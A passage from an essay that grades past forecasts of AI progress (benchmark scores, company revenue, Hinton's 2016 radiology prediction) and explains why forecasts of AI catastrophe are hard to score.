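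The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, which was almost thirty years too late. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of doing so by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a very hard math test, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most of the expert panel expected, but the best score had reached 94 percent by September.

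Forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or total economic output so far. Todd, who chose which forecasts to include, isn't a neutral judge, because he had argued since early 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. But the errors are too large and too consistent to have come from his choices.

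Specialists had not always underestimated the pace of AI progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared what had happened by the time of ChatGPT with the predictions of 352 AI scientists surveyed about six years earlier, and judged those predictions "just right" overall. The later errors are therefore probably due in part to the speed-up in progress. Todd says he had set his estimates halfway between the older, slower trend and a faster one that began in 2024, and the faster one continued.

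Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the forecasts of 421 volunteers, who as a group did surprisingly well. Three-quarters of them saw more than a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly, and most of those with any experience in AI had five years or less.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
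| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, breaking into programs | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These volunteers expected higher scores on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 than most of the eminent panel later expected by the end of 2026. This is only one test, but the difference is what we would expect if long experience in AI made people slow to notice that progress had sped up. The volunteers' fears don't seem to have distorted their view of the technology, although they did overestimate how many other people would share those fears. Volunteers who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast about as accurately as the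 rest.

*AI 2027*, the best-known alarming scenario, predicted faster progress than occurred but was closer than most forecasts. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's writers, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They later raised that figure to 75 percent.

Todd's favorable verdict on company leaders depends on how one scores late predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts a prediction as missed if it hasn't come true by its deadline, so one that comes true six months late scores the same as one that never does. By September 2026 it had settled five famous predictions and marked four as missed, including one by Sam Altman of OpenAI and one by Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

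### Hinton and the radiologists

The oldest miss in the ledger is Geoffrey Hinton's. At a 2016 conference in Toronto, he said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because it was obvious that AI would read scans better than they did within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. In 2025, American diagnostic radiology training programs offered a record 1,208 places, according to Deena Mousa in the magazine *Works in Progress*.

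Hinton knew as much as anyone about how neural networks learn to recognize images, but he was an outsider to medicine. Radiologists spend much of their time on work other than reading scans, such as advising other doctors and performing procedures. Hospitals also need a licensed doctor to take responsibility for a diagnosis, and insurers mostly pay for work done by doctors rather than software. In 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

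A radiologist who wasn't worried about AI in 2016 was right about the job market for at least nine years. That radiologist would have looked much like Yampolskiy's Uber driver, an insider who was sure of an old skill and was hearing about a new technology from someone who understood it. A medical student who took Hinton's advice in 2016 would have given up a well-paid career for a bad reason, whatever AI later does to radiology.

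This is only one prediction, and people remember it because it failed, but it fits the other records. Specialists have recently underestimated AI's abilities, and forecasts that AI would quickly replace workers have mostly been too early. On questions about jobs or catastrophe, AI specialists are partly outsiders. So are superforecasters, who may know more about institutions but less about AI.

### Why nobody can score the catastrophe forecasts

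Researchers can check predictions about test scores and revenue within a year or two, but they learn almost nothing about the risk of catastrophe from years in which none happens. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 percent and AI experts put it at 0.35 percent. If none happens by 2030, the superforecasters will have given that outcome 99.99 percent and the experts 99.65 percent, a ratio of 1.003. If none happens by 2050, the ratio will still be only about 1.045, and a person who had trusted both groups equally would then favor the superforecasters by 51 to 49. A catastrophe by 2030 would favor the experts by 35 to 1, but that evidence would come too late to help prevent it.

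Tetlock had recognized this problem before the tournament began. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) described ordinary forecasting tournaments as badly suited to questions about extinction because feedback is slow and good substitutes for the final outcome are hard to find. AI systems don't remove the difficulty. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that these systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but that researchers don't yet know how the systems' accuracy declines on less familiar kinds of questions.

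Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to score. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters, who are practiced generalists, gave 70 percent, and the public gave 35 percent. Both experts and superforecasters think that such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to come by 2035, so the forecasts could be partly tested fairly soon. The result would still be weak evidence about extinction, since many dangerous technologies have killed 50 people without threatening everyone.

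Forecasters also see more risk from AI if progress is faster. In the same survey, the median expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if progress to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. By 2030, forecasters will be able to tell from AI's scores on tests and tasks which of those conditions held, but not whether either risk estimate was good.
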